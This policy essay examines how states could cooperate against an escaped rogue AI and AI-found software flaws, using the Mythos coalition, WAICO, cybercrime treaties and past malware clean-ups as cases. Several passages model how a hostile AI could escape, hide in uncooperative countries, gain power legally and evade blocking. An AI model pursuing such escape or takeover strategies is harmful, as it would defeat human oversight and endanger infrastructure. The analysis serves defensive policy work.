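The United States and China have already tried to limit one kind of hacking while continuing another. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets that would give its own firms an advantage. They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. It came months after the United States discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of about 22 million people, and American officials believed those hackers were working for China.

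Commercial hacking did fall. The security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China, reported in 2016 that their break-ins had declined sharply. But the decline had started in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. American criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014, the threat of sanctions and Xi's reorganisation of the military may all have contributed, so it's hard to say how much the agreement helped. The improvement didn't last. In December 2018, in the middle of a trade war, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from companies in at least a dozen countries in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and officials in Washington accused China of breaking its promise.

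The theft of the personnel records also shows how people might react to a future claim that "the AI went rogue." In December 2015, after the first ministerial talks, Xinhua reported that an investigation had found the theft was an ordinary crime, not the work of the state. The Americans had no way to verify this, and many didn't believe it.

Defending together against rogue AI would require less sacrifice than the 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking. That agreement required China to give up hacking that was useful to it, whereas a country that removes an escaped AI from its own servers benefits at once. But violations would probably be harder to detect. American companies could often tell when their data had been stolen, so the US government had some idea whether China was keeping its word. A government that failed to pass on a warning about a rogue AI might never be found out.

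On this record, the United States and China could probably cooperate against a rogue AI while still spying on each other, as long as the cooperation was limited. They could exchange the AI's signatures and addresses, and each could remove it from its own territory. Sharing their best models or a common reserve of chips would require far more trust than they had in 2015, and such an arrangement would probably not survive their next quarrel. That quarrel may come soon, since the day after the Shenzhen meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the tests of the détente.

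## Would states outside the coalition have reason to accept it?

Even if the United States and China fought a rogue AI together, nearly every other government would have no part in the effort. Those governments would still run software the coalition had repaired, and might find the coalition's agents working on computers in their territory. They have good reason to accept a coalition that repairs its own members' products and gives everyone the patches, but much less reason to accept one that decides who may use a model or changes machines abroad without asking.

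An institution is legitimate if others have reason to accept its decisions other than fear of its power. People use the word "legitimacy" both for whether outsiders do accept an institution and for whether they should. These can differ. A poor country with no alternative may go along with an unfair arrangement, and a rival may reject a fair one because of who proposed it.

### Three criteria, and the openness to check them

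In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) set out a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They hold that a legitimate institution has a right to rule, meaning that its officials are morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and that others have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. For example, someone who has agreed to a club's rules has a reason to follow even the pointless ones.

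They don't think the consent of states is enough. A dictator who has no right to speak for a population can't pass that right on by signing a treaty. A poor democracy that joins because staying out would ruin its economy hasn't chosen freely either. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. Worldwide democracy would be a better source of authority, but the institutions for it don't exist. Buchanan and Keohane therefore presume that a global body is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, and they add three criteria:

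- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- *Comparative benefit.* It must provide something people couldn't otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better.
- *Institutional integrity.* What it does must not differ grossly from its own stated procedures and goals.

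An institution can fall short on one of these criteria and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. Its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them.

Outsiders usually can't check any of this without the institution's help, so Buchanan and Keohane count a persistent refusal to release the necessary information as evidence against the institution. They note that the World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its largest donors, so being accountable to someone isn't enough. People outside need enough information to argue about whom the institution should answer to.

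### How the coalition measures up

The legitimacy criteria apply when the coalition imposes burdens on others by withholding a model, denying them chips or entering their computers. A bank that uses Mythos to repair its own code isn't governing anyone, so it needs little legitimacy.

Software repair easily passes the moral test. A botched repair that stopped a hospital's computers could threaten people's physical safety, but a single accident isn't persistent injustice. Amodei's proposal to disrupt autocracies from the inside would be much harder to defend, depending on who got hurt.

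The coalition might also seem unjust because it leaves so many people out. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. So Anthropic does no injustice merely by failing to scan the software of every hospital in Kenya. But that reasoning doesn't excuse a coalition that withholds a finished patch to make Kenya join, because sharing it takes almost no resources.

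The coalition does fairly well on comparative benefit for now, because no broader body has a model as good as Mythos or the chips to run it at scale. But it could compare poorly with a more open version of itself. If Anthropic could admit ten more countries' emergency response teams at little risk, it would need a reason to leave them out.

Integrity is the weakest point, because the coalition's stated purpose is defence. The coalition would fail the test if its members regularly reported flaws in widely used software to intelligence agencies instead of the software's maintainers. Unequal treatment could have the same effect. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. A coalition would show the same favouritism if it published security criteria but admitted careless applicants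 from friendly countries and refused careful ones from countries Washington disliked.

The record on openness is mixed. Anthropic publishes running totals and a ledger of its open-source findings, which allowed VulnCheck to dispute its success. Buchanan and Keohane want this kind of outside criticism. The process for choosing members is less open. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level of access, and a company in Jakarta that they turned down would need an independent body to hear its complaint. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. But once a patch was released, the coalition could publish the date it found the flaw, so that outsiders could see how long it had kept the flaw secret.

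### How excluded governments reacted in 2026

China reacted with suspicion. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes officials who promoted open, cheap AI in public while privately fearing that Mythos could become an offensive weapon. The fear became public in September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about it in the journal of China's internet regulator. He said Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a point at which AI is making it much easier to find flaws and develop malware, posing a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen gave no example of an attack.

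Chen is not a neutral judge, since American prosecutors have linked his ministry to large thefts of company secrets. His article is still good evidence about whether the coalition would in fact be accepted, because he signed it as a serving minister and an official journal published it.

In the Foreign Ministry's best-known remark of that month, spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. He was responding to an essay in which Amodei called for continued limits on chip sales to China, rather than to the restrictions on Mythos.

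India asked for access to Mythos. On April 23 its finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the technology minister and the heads of banks to discuss the risks from Mythos, ThePrint reported. No Indian company was believed to be in the first group with access, and Sitharaman confirmed that officials were talking to both Washington and Anthropic (cioNetworks, *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access*, 2026). The government wanted equitable access so that India's critical infrastructure would not be at risk, according to Kumar's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (2026).

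India got some access to Anthropic's Mythos. In early June a handful of Indian organisations in banking, telecoms and cybersecurity received the model, but the big Indian IT companies did not, according to Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). About ten days later the United States imposed its export control, and the Economic Times podcast *Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026) described India as suddenly cut off. American officials then assured India that its access to advanced AI would continue (OECD, *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies*, 2026). By July the technology ministry was testing critical code with other companies' models while still asking for Mythos 5, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026).

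Indian officials seem to have objected mainly to being left out, not to the idea that a company should choose who gets a dangerous model. This is a kind of acceptance, but it rests on self-interest, and the officials became more cautious as soon as the benefit looked unreliable.

The clearest move by Brazil and several African states was to join a new Chinese-led organisation in July, but this is not good evidence of a protest against Glasswing. China had proposed the organisation nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) reports that Ethiopia's technology ministry explained its membership as a commitment to AI and to international partnerships, and mentions no complaint about American models. These governments may still resent restricted access.

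### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 16, with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in the audience. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". But WAICO is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

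Twelve of the World AI Cooperation Organization's founders are Asian and ten are African, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia (Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

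A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed body with 14 other international arrangements for AI. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored how strongly each founding text emphasises certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined the scores in an index:

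orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also scored breadth of membership from 0 (a small club) to 1 (a body open to every state). They gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Body | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
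| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that share its values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States that share its values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States that share its values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO fills a gap. The Western clubs admit states that already share their values and concentrate on rights and safety. The UN bodies admit every state but are committed to human rights. WAICO would admit any state regardless of how it governs, and would concentrate on helping countries that lack AI. None of the eight Western and like-minded arrangements in the sample focused mainly on development, so there is demand for such a body.

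However, the two poles look opposite partly because of the formula. It subtracts the safety score from the development score, so a body that gave equal weight to both would land near the middle, even though the two aims are compatible. China's own action plan for AI governance lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. The scores are also based on founding statements, and nobody outside the team has tested whether other readers would give the same scores.

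Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO, and events since July mostly support them. They expected its members to be mainly developing countries outside the Western bodies, which fits Laos, Pakistan and Cameroon. They expected no political condition for joining, and the published summaries of the agreement contain none. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both, which suggests some governments don't see a choice between two camps. India is in the Global Partnership but stayed out of WAICO, and an opinion article in The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) raised the concern that this would reduce its influence.

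WAICO has some claim to represent more of the world than an American-led coalition would, since six of its members (China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia and Ethiopia) have about three-tenths of the world's people. But its 38 members are only a fifth of the UN's membership, and hardly more than the 35 countries listed on the American-led AI Opportunity Statement. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an unelected government's signature also adds little to WAICO's claim. However, they warn that democracies tend to ignore foreigners' interests, so a coalition of rich democracies can't claim to represent Ethiopians merely because its own members hold elections.

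China may also struggle to keep its promise of openness. Officials have met Alibaba, ByteDance and other firms to discuss restricting access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026). If Beijing imposed such restrictions while telling WAICO's members that AI should be shared, the organisation would have an integrity problem much like the Americans'.

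WAICO isn't yet a substitute for the coalition in defending against rogue AI. Its announced purposes are cooperation, governance and training, and they include no role in stopping an attack. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports the ratification but doesn't mention such a role either. Chinese companies also own only about 5% of the world's AI compute.

### The UN's dialogue

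The UN has the better claim to include everyone. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states participate continuously in the most important international work on AI. In 2024, the UN's advisory body looked at seven such initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel, which reports each year on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all governments can discuss them. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* explains that both are consultative and cannot enforce anything. It calls the UN the most inclusive forum for peace and security but not the most agile. In earlier UN talks on cyber security, the EU and several developing countries wanted to prioritize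 threats from AI, while the United States and Israel opposed going into detail because they thought the subject lay outside the talks' mandate.

The dialogue could help make a defence acceptable to outside states, even though it can't run one. A coalition could use it to report what it has found, whom it has refused and what it has done on foreign machines, and to take questions from governments that have no other way to ask them. This would meet part of Buchanan and Keohane's demand for openness without giving Russia or any other state a veto over a patch.

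### A club treaty and a universal treaty on cybercrime

Governments have already tried both kinds of membership for cybercrime, a closely related problem. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature in 2001. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped write it. It requires members to outlaw crimes such as hacking and to help one another collect electronic evidence. Other countries can join only by invitation, and every existing party has to agree.

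About 80 countries now belong, including Ghana, Nigeria and Brazil, so a group can start small and grow much larger when its rules are useful. But India has stayed out, partly because it did not help draft the rules, and Brazil gave the same reason for many years before joining in 2022. Russia objected to a clause that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without going through the second country's government, if whoever may lawfully disclose the data consents.

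Russia pressed for a UN treaty instead. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin drafting one over American and European opposition. Five years later it adopted the text without a vote. The treaty gained 72 signatories in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia and the EU but not the United States. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

Wider membership changed the purpose of the rules. The UN convention lets governments request electronic evidence about any crime that carries a sentence of four years or more, whether or not it involved hacking. Human-rights groups fear that repressive governments will use this to pursue critics abroad. But the convention also includes human-rights safeguards and grounds for refusing a request, and Iran's attempt to delete one of the safeguards failed by a wide margin. So the democracies gained some protections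 by taking part in a negotiation they hadn't wanted.

The Budapest Convention and the UN cybercrime convention suggest that a defensive coalition should begin with a limited membership, since Budapest had been in force for 20 years before the UN finished its text. They also suggest that the coalition should invite likely future members to help write the rules. India has objected for more than two decades to being left out of drafting Budapest, and that objection would have been easy to prevent. Neither treaty gives states a general right to change computers in another country, and the UN convention expressly bars a state from exercising powers in another country's territory that are reserved for that country's authorities.

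### Who may clean a computer in another country?

Police have done it anyway. Emotet was a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malware. In January 2021, police from eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and France, seized the servers that controlled it. Infected machines regularly checked those servers for updates, so the police put their own file there, and machines around the world downloaded it. On April 25 the file removed Emotet from them. The US Justice Department counted about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide.

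German and Dutch authorities acted under their own countries' laws, on servers in their own territory, but their action affected machines wherever they were. Nobody asked the owners, and there is no public sign that most of the governments concerned gave permission. Few complained, probably because the file did no harm and nobody sympathised with the criminals.

The clean-up of the PlugX malware went differently. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had used PlugX for spying, and one version, which its makers seem to have abandoned, spread by itself through USB sticks. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address of one of its control servers for $7. Over six months, infected machines contacted Sekoia from about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which Sekoia could technically have sent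 to all of them, but it let each country's authorities decide whether to go ahead.

| | Emotet, 2021 | PlugX, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | German and Dutch authorities, for servers on their own soil | Each country that took part, for machines on its own soil |
| Where it worked | Wherever a machine fetched the file | About ten countries with Sekoia's help, and the United States |
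| How much it cleaned | Most machines that were still connected | A small part of the infection |

French prosecutors were the first to act against PlugX, in July 2024. Sekoia eventually sent about 59,000 deletion commands to some 5,500 addresses on behalf of ten countries. In the United States, the FBI obtained warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania and removed PlugX from about 4,200 computers. Asking for permission respected every country's authority, but it left most of the machines infected and took months, during which an escaped AI would spread.

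Governments disagree about whether a state needs permission to act on computers in another country. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that international law has no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. States must not coerce one another in matters that each is free to decide, but deleting malware from a company's server does not coerce anyone. On this view, a British agency could remove malware from computers in Brazil without breaking international law, although it might break Brazilian law. In 2019 the French armed forces ministry took the opposite position, that a foreign state can breach French sovereignty simply by penetrating French systems or producing effects on French territory by digital means.

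Many of the states outside any likely coalition hold positions closer to France's. Brazil told the UN in 2021 that violating another state's sovereignty by digital means is unlawful. The African Union's 55 members went further in 2024. Their common position sets no minimum level of harm, so it treats any unauthorised access by a state to systems on another's territory as illegal. On that reading, cleaning up servers in Nairobi without authorisation would be unlawful even if it helped, as would spying that did no harm.

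Even the strict view allows some exceptions in an emergency. Under the international rule on necessity, a state may do something otherwise unlawful if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and if it doesn't seriously damage another state's essential interests. Stopping an AI that was attacking hospitals from a server in Nairobi might qualify if nobody there could be reached, but removing spyware that had been on the machine for three years would not. Necessity excuses an act in a particular case, so a coalition couldn't use it to justify permanently patrolling other countries' networks.

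### What the law would forbid a defensive AI to do

Some people conclude, more pessimistically, that defensive AIs which obey the law could not stop every hostile one. The people or organisations that run a defensive AI are liable for what it does. A security company may use its AI to protect its clients' networks, but the company commits a crime if the AI breaks into someone else's server to delete a hostile AI. Police who run a defensive AI have wider powers, but only inside their own country and usually only after somebody has broken the law. An army or intelligence service can act abroad, though the other state may regard this as an act of war.

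A hostile AI has no such limits. It can steal money, take over servers and hide in whichever country is slowest to cooperate. With its owner's approval, it might also spend a long time gaining power legally, such as by buying companies and persuading officials. The police would then have no grounds to intervene until it was too late. If one such gap is enough for a takeover, strong defences elsewhere don't help.

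The argument identifies a weakness in the hope that holding most of the world's compute will be enough. A coalition may own 90% of the world's chips, but if a third of the infected machines are in countries that refuse it entry, more chips won't remove the AI from those machines. Karnofsky would answer that police face far more constraints than criminals and still mostly win, with help from the law. Criminals have to stay hidden while working around courts that can order a cloud company to close an account or a bank to freeze one, and around witnesses who come forward because they trust the police.

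Legislators can also change the law beforehand, for instance by letting network operators disconnect a machine running an escaped model. But the police comparison is strongest inside one country, where a single legal system covers both the burglar and the victim. Across borders, the defender depends on foreign governments, which are more likely to cooperate with a coalition they consider legitimate. The defence therefore requires outsiders' acceptance for practical as well as moral reasons.

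### Protection that nobody voted for

The best argument for an exclusive coalition is that outsiders benefit from it even though they have no say in it. A repaired flaw in Linux protects a hospital in Addis Ababa as well as one in Boston. Anthropic didn't need Ethiopia's approval to find the flaw, and waiting for it would have left both hospitals exposed. In May, the Indian company Infosys was already testing its Finacle banking system against Mythos and trying to develop patches, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Banks in many countries use Finacle, so these patches could protect customers whose governments have no connection with Glasswing.

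States outside the coalition don't automatically benefit when it publishes a patch, because the patch also helps attackers find the flaw. Suppose a hospital in one of these states needs 60 days to install any patch, and attackers need 10 days to turn a published patch into an attack. If the coalition finds a flaw and publishes a patch, the hospital is exposed for 50 days. Without the coalition, there might be a 30% chance that attackers would find the flaw themselves and use it for 100 days before anyone wrote a patch. The hospital would then need another 60 days to install the patch, so its expected exposure would be 30% of 160 days, or 48 days. It would therefore be slightly worse off with the coalition's help. If somebody also helped it install patches within 20 days, its exposure would fall to 10 days, and it would be much better off than without the coalition.

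These figures are invented and probably too pessimistic, since attackers never use most published flaws. Mosk's study found that the extra flaws disclosed by Glasswing firms had not led to more attacks. But it didn't examine whether people in poor countries who are slow to install fixes did worse than others, and the defence is most doubtful for them.

Even a large benefit to outside states doesn't give the coalition a right to rule them. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish whether an institution serves someone's interests from whether it has authority over them. A surgeon who could cure a patient still needs the patient's consent, unless the patient is unconscious and dying. Software updates mostly meet this requirement, because a machine's owner can usually decide whether to install them. Remote clean-ups don't, and neither does a decision in Washington to stop an Indian bank from using a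 model it relies on.

Buchanan and Keohane also give a practical reason for the coalition to want more than gratitude. Support based only on self-interest can disappear when circumstances change, whereas people who think an institution deserves support may keep supporting it through a bad year. India's ministry began testing other models within weeks of the June cutoff. An excluded government that accepts the coalition only for its patches has no reason to open its networks during an emergency when the coalition needs access and has nothing immediate to offer in return.

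## Can defence reach other countries without a bloc?

A hospital can install the patches that come out of Project Glasswing even if its government has no part in the project. Once the maker of a widely used program publishes a patch, anyone can use it, including people in rival countries. But early warnings, the models themselves and help during an attack reach only the people someone chooses to give them to.

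### What spreads and what members can keep

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to keep anyone out. A patch for widely used software comes close, because it costs almost nothing to copy and the publisher would struggle to keep it from one country while sending it to millions of machines elsewhere.

| Defence | Does it reach outsiders by itself? | Can members keep it to themselves? |
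|---|---|---|
| Patch for widely used software | Yes, if someone installs it | Only until publication |
| Early warning of a flaw | No | Yes, until the patch is out |
| The model that finds flaws | No, unless anyone may download it | Yes |
| Experts' help during an attack | No | Yes |

Experts are also scarce. A team cleaning up a power company in Lima can't also be in Nairobi, so a coalition would have to ration this help even if it wanted to give it to everyone.

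Patching also leaves gaps, mainly in less well-known products. Stephens (2026), in *Middle powers in the age of Anthropic's Mythos*, quotes a spokesperson for the Taiwanese security company Devcore, who worries less about Windows or Chrome than about routers, printers and medical devices. Microsoft and Google have the staff to fix their products quickly, but many makers of these devices have neither the staff nor early access to Mythos.

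### One flaw on its way to a hospital

Suppose a Glasswing member uses Mythos to find a flaw in a free software library that many programs use to open medical scans. A doctored scan can take over the computer that opens it. A German company has built the library into its imaging system, and a hospital in Lusaka, Zambia, uses that system. The dates are invented:

| Day | What happens | Who knows about the flaw |
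|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model finds the flaw | The member, and any other members it tells |
| 10 | A specialist confirms the flaw and reports it to the library's maintainer | Those members, the specialist and the maintainer |
| 40 | The maintainer publishes a patch | Anyone who looks, including attackers |
| 70 | The German company sends out an update that includes the patch | Anyone who looks |
| 100 | The hospital installs the update | Anyone who looks |

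For the first 40 days, only members and the people helping them repair the flaw know about it. Members can protect themselves by blocking suspicious scans. The hospital can't, but it is in danger only if an attacker finds the flaw independently.

The next 60 days are probably more dangerous for the hospital, because the patch shows attackers where to look. Devcore's spokesperson says that developing a working attack from a program's code used to take days and now takes minutes.

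The coalition could shorten the wait without telling the hospital or the Zambian government in advance. If it warned the German company on day 10, the company could have its update ready on day 40, and the hospital could install it on day 70. The coalition could also warn the security company that filters the hospital's traffic, so that the company could block doctored scans from the day the patch came out. A warning to a few suppliers can protect people in many countries. But any of those suppliers might leak the flaw or use it, so somebody has to decide which ones to trust.

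### How rivals contained the Conficker worm

In 2009, companies and institutions from several countries, including China and the United States, worked together against Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself). Conficker used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on October 23, 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The fullest account is *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the consultancy The Rendon Group wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security after interviewing 15 of the people involved.

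To get orders from the worm's author, infected computers used a formula to produce a new list of 250 domain names each day, the same on every computer, and tried to contact them. The author had to register only one of those names to reach the computers. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could calculate future names and register them first.

*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that Support Intelligence began by registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. That was too much for one small firm, and in February 2009 a larger group took over. It included Microsoft, antivirus companies such as Symantec and F-Secure, university researchers, and the registries that manage each domain ending. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the world's domain names, waived its fees to make blocking the names cheaper.

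The worm's second version also used domain names ending in .cn, so the group needed China's help. The Chinese registry, which has close ties to the government, agreed to block the names soon after a public holiday. Some analysts told the Rendon Group that the registry also took over names that already had owners, without checking first. But China kept its own data on the infected machines that tried to contact those names, and attempts to share such data between China and the United States caused conflict in the group.

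The author then raised the number of names from 250 to 50,000 a day and spread them across the domain endings of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to find and persuade the registries. Some refused to act without a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The great majority cooperated, and by April 1, when the new names came into use, the group had blocked them all.

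The new version made each machine try only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single name that the defenders missed would reach about 1% of the machines that day. But the machines could also pass updates directly to one another, and blocking names did not prevent this. A week later the author used this route to install software that sent spam, along with a fake antivirus program designed to frighten people into paying.

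The group never cleaned most of the infected computers, which its members considered its biggest failure. Conficker accepted only instructions signed with its author's secret key, so the defenders couldn't order it to delete itself the way police later did with Emotet. The computers' owners had to remove it. Piscitello cites an estimate of about seven million infected machines in October 2009, a year after Microsoft released the patch. India and Brazil had particularly many. The Rendon Group suggests that pirated copies of Windows were one reason, since updates didn't always work on them and some users avoided the update service.

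The response to the Conficker worm is good evidence that rivals can defend together when each has to do little. A registry only had to withhold some domain names it already controlled, which revealed no secrets and gave nobody a useful weapon. Nobody had identified the worm's author, so helping didn't mean taking sides against a state. The Americans and the Chinese had trouble over sharing data, which required more trust.

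An escaped AI would be harder to contain this way. The defenders could calculate the worm's next moves weeks ahead because its formula was fixed, but an AI might change how its copies communicate as soon as someone blocked the old method. Three weeks of telephone calls would also be far too slow. ICANN found during the emergency that some of its contact details for registries were wrong, and later set up a faster procedure for registries that need to depart from their contracts during an attack. Governments and cloud companies could prepare for an escaped AI in similar ways.

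### Politics among the response teams

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is the nearest thing to a permanent Conficker group. National agencies and companies use it to share information about attacks and get to know their counterparts. SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) puts FIRST's membership at more than 820 teams in over 110 countries.

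In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian members. One was a team at the security company Kaspersky, which in 2009 had helped pay to register Conficker's domain names. Kaspersky (2022) called the decision harmful to the whole industry and appealed to the principle that experts from different countries should cooperate impartially. FIRST had a reasonable worry, because response teams tell one another about attacks in progress, and a Russian company may be unable to refuse if its government demands that information. But malware spreads between Russia and other countries, and a suspended team is less likely to warn others about what it sees in Russia.

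FIRST is also an American organisation, so American law can determine who takes part. It suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of changes to US export restrictions. But Ukraine has gained from membership. *The Ministry of Defence's Cyber Incident Response Center is now a member*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes how the ministry's team was using its new membership to build closer ties with response teams at Cisco, IBM and Microsoft.

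The problem goes well beyond FIRST. For *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Dominioni and Hinkel (2025) consulted national response teams from 12 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Japan and South Africa. They found that some teams avoid colleagues whose governments have a different foreign policy, share information only in exchange for something, or answer a request for help only once the attack is spreading to their own country. They recommend that governments give these teams a neutral role, separate from their other functions. A government could promise this neutrality more easily than it could prove it, especially if its team is part of a defence ministry.

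China's reporting rule gives other countries a more specific reason for caution. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of finding them, usually before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry shares these reports with China's national response team. The team's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and a company that has worked for the Chinese military and has links to a large data theft in the United States. So if a Glasswing member warned a Chinese hospital supplier about the flaw in the medical-scan library on day 10, Chinese intelligence could learn of it long before the patch came out on day 40.

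Cary and Del Rosso show that the flaws can reach hackers, but not how often hackers use them. Microsoft thought the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese attacks using previously unknown flaws, but Cary and Del Rosso warn that Microsoft's data covered less than a year. They also point out that American policy has reduced useful reports. After the United States put certain Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, those companies reported significantly fewer flaws to foreign software makers.

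A company that works in both the United States and China can face conflicting rules on sharing information about software flaws. Linklaters' *US-China Tech* explains that American export rules revised in May 2022 substantially limit China's access to this information, while Chinese law requires companies to hand it over.

Microsoft has tried to keep Chinese security firms in its early-warning programme, MAPP, while telling them less. MAPP gives security companies worldwide advance details of flaws in Microsoft's products so they can protect their customers. In July 2025, hackers attacked hundreds of companies and government agencies through Microsoft's SharePoint software, and Microsoft investigated whether someone in the programme had leaked the flaws. It then reduced what it tells firms in countries where "they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg's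 *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

About a dozen Chinese companies were in the programme. They used to receive sample code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that they now get a general description at the same time as the patch. Their customers can still install the patch, but the companies have lost the head start they used to prepare protection for customers who are slow to install it.

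Microsoft's restriction applies where firms have a legal duty to report, so it would also cover a friendly country with the same kind of law, and China could escape it by changing its rule. This is fairer than excluding firms for being Chinese, although the immediate result is much the same. The restriction also left another route open. ProPublica found that engineers in China, supervised by an engineer in the United States, had been fixing bugs in the version of SharePoint that the hackers attacked.

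### Alignment or coordination

Middle powers have some influence over which defences they receive. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House on June 3, describes two choices. One is alignment, in which a country offers data, energy or preferential treatment to American or Chinese AI companies in return for access to their best models. The other is coordination, in which middle powers prepare for crises together. In February, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House had also suggested specialising in one part of the AI supply chain or using models from several countries, in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026).

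The case for aligning with the United States or China is that the next model as capable as Mythos will probably come from one of them. But Chatham House warned that alignment doesn't guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis, and nine days later the Commerce Department's order cut off even Britain. Taiwan's role in making AI chips gives it a stronger bargaining position than almost any other middle power, yet in June a Taiwanese security researcher, Shih-Hao Chang, was still arguing that it should get access to the best models for cyber defence.

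For coordination, Chatham House proposes building on the existing network of government bodies that study AI risks, whose members include Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The network would share information about threats and support rapid response teams that can cross borders. Governments would also form groups with companies to exchange warnings, and would negotiate jointly with AI developers. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private back channels between rival governments, or between governments and companies. These would be especially useful if the official talks between Washington and Beijing stalled.

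Much of this would work without the strongest models. In the Lusaka example, a visiting response team could use ordinary tools to disconnect the imaging system, install the update or restore files from a backup. Chatham House describes the 2017 worm that disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide. A young researcher stopped it by finding its kill switch. A back channel needs no AI, and it could carry a warning about an escaped model if none came through the official channel.

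Coordination would help much less during the first 40 days, when only members know of the flaw, because middle powers can't share warnings about flaws that none of them has found. If attackers had a stronger model, a response team might clean one hospital after another without finding out how the attackers were getting in. It would need help from at least one country with access to a comparable model. Britain is the obvious candidate because its AI Security Institute tests new American models early, but the developers or the US government might not let it share what it learns.

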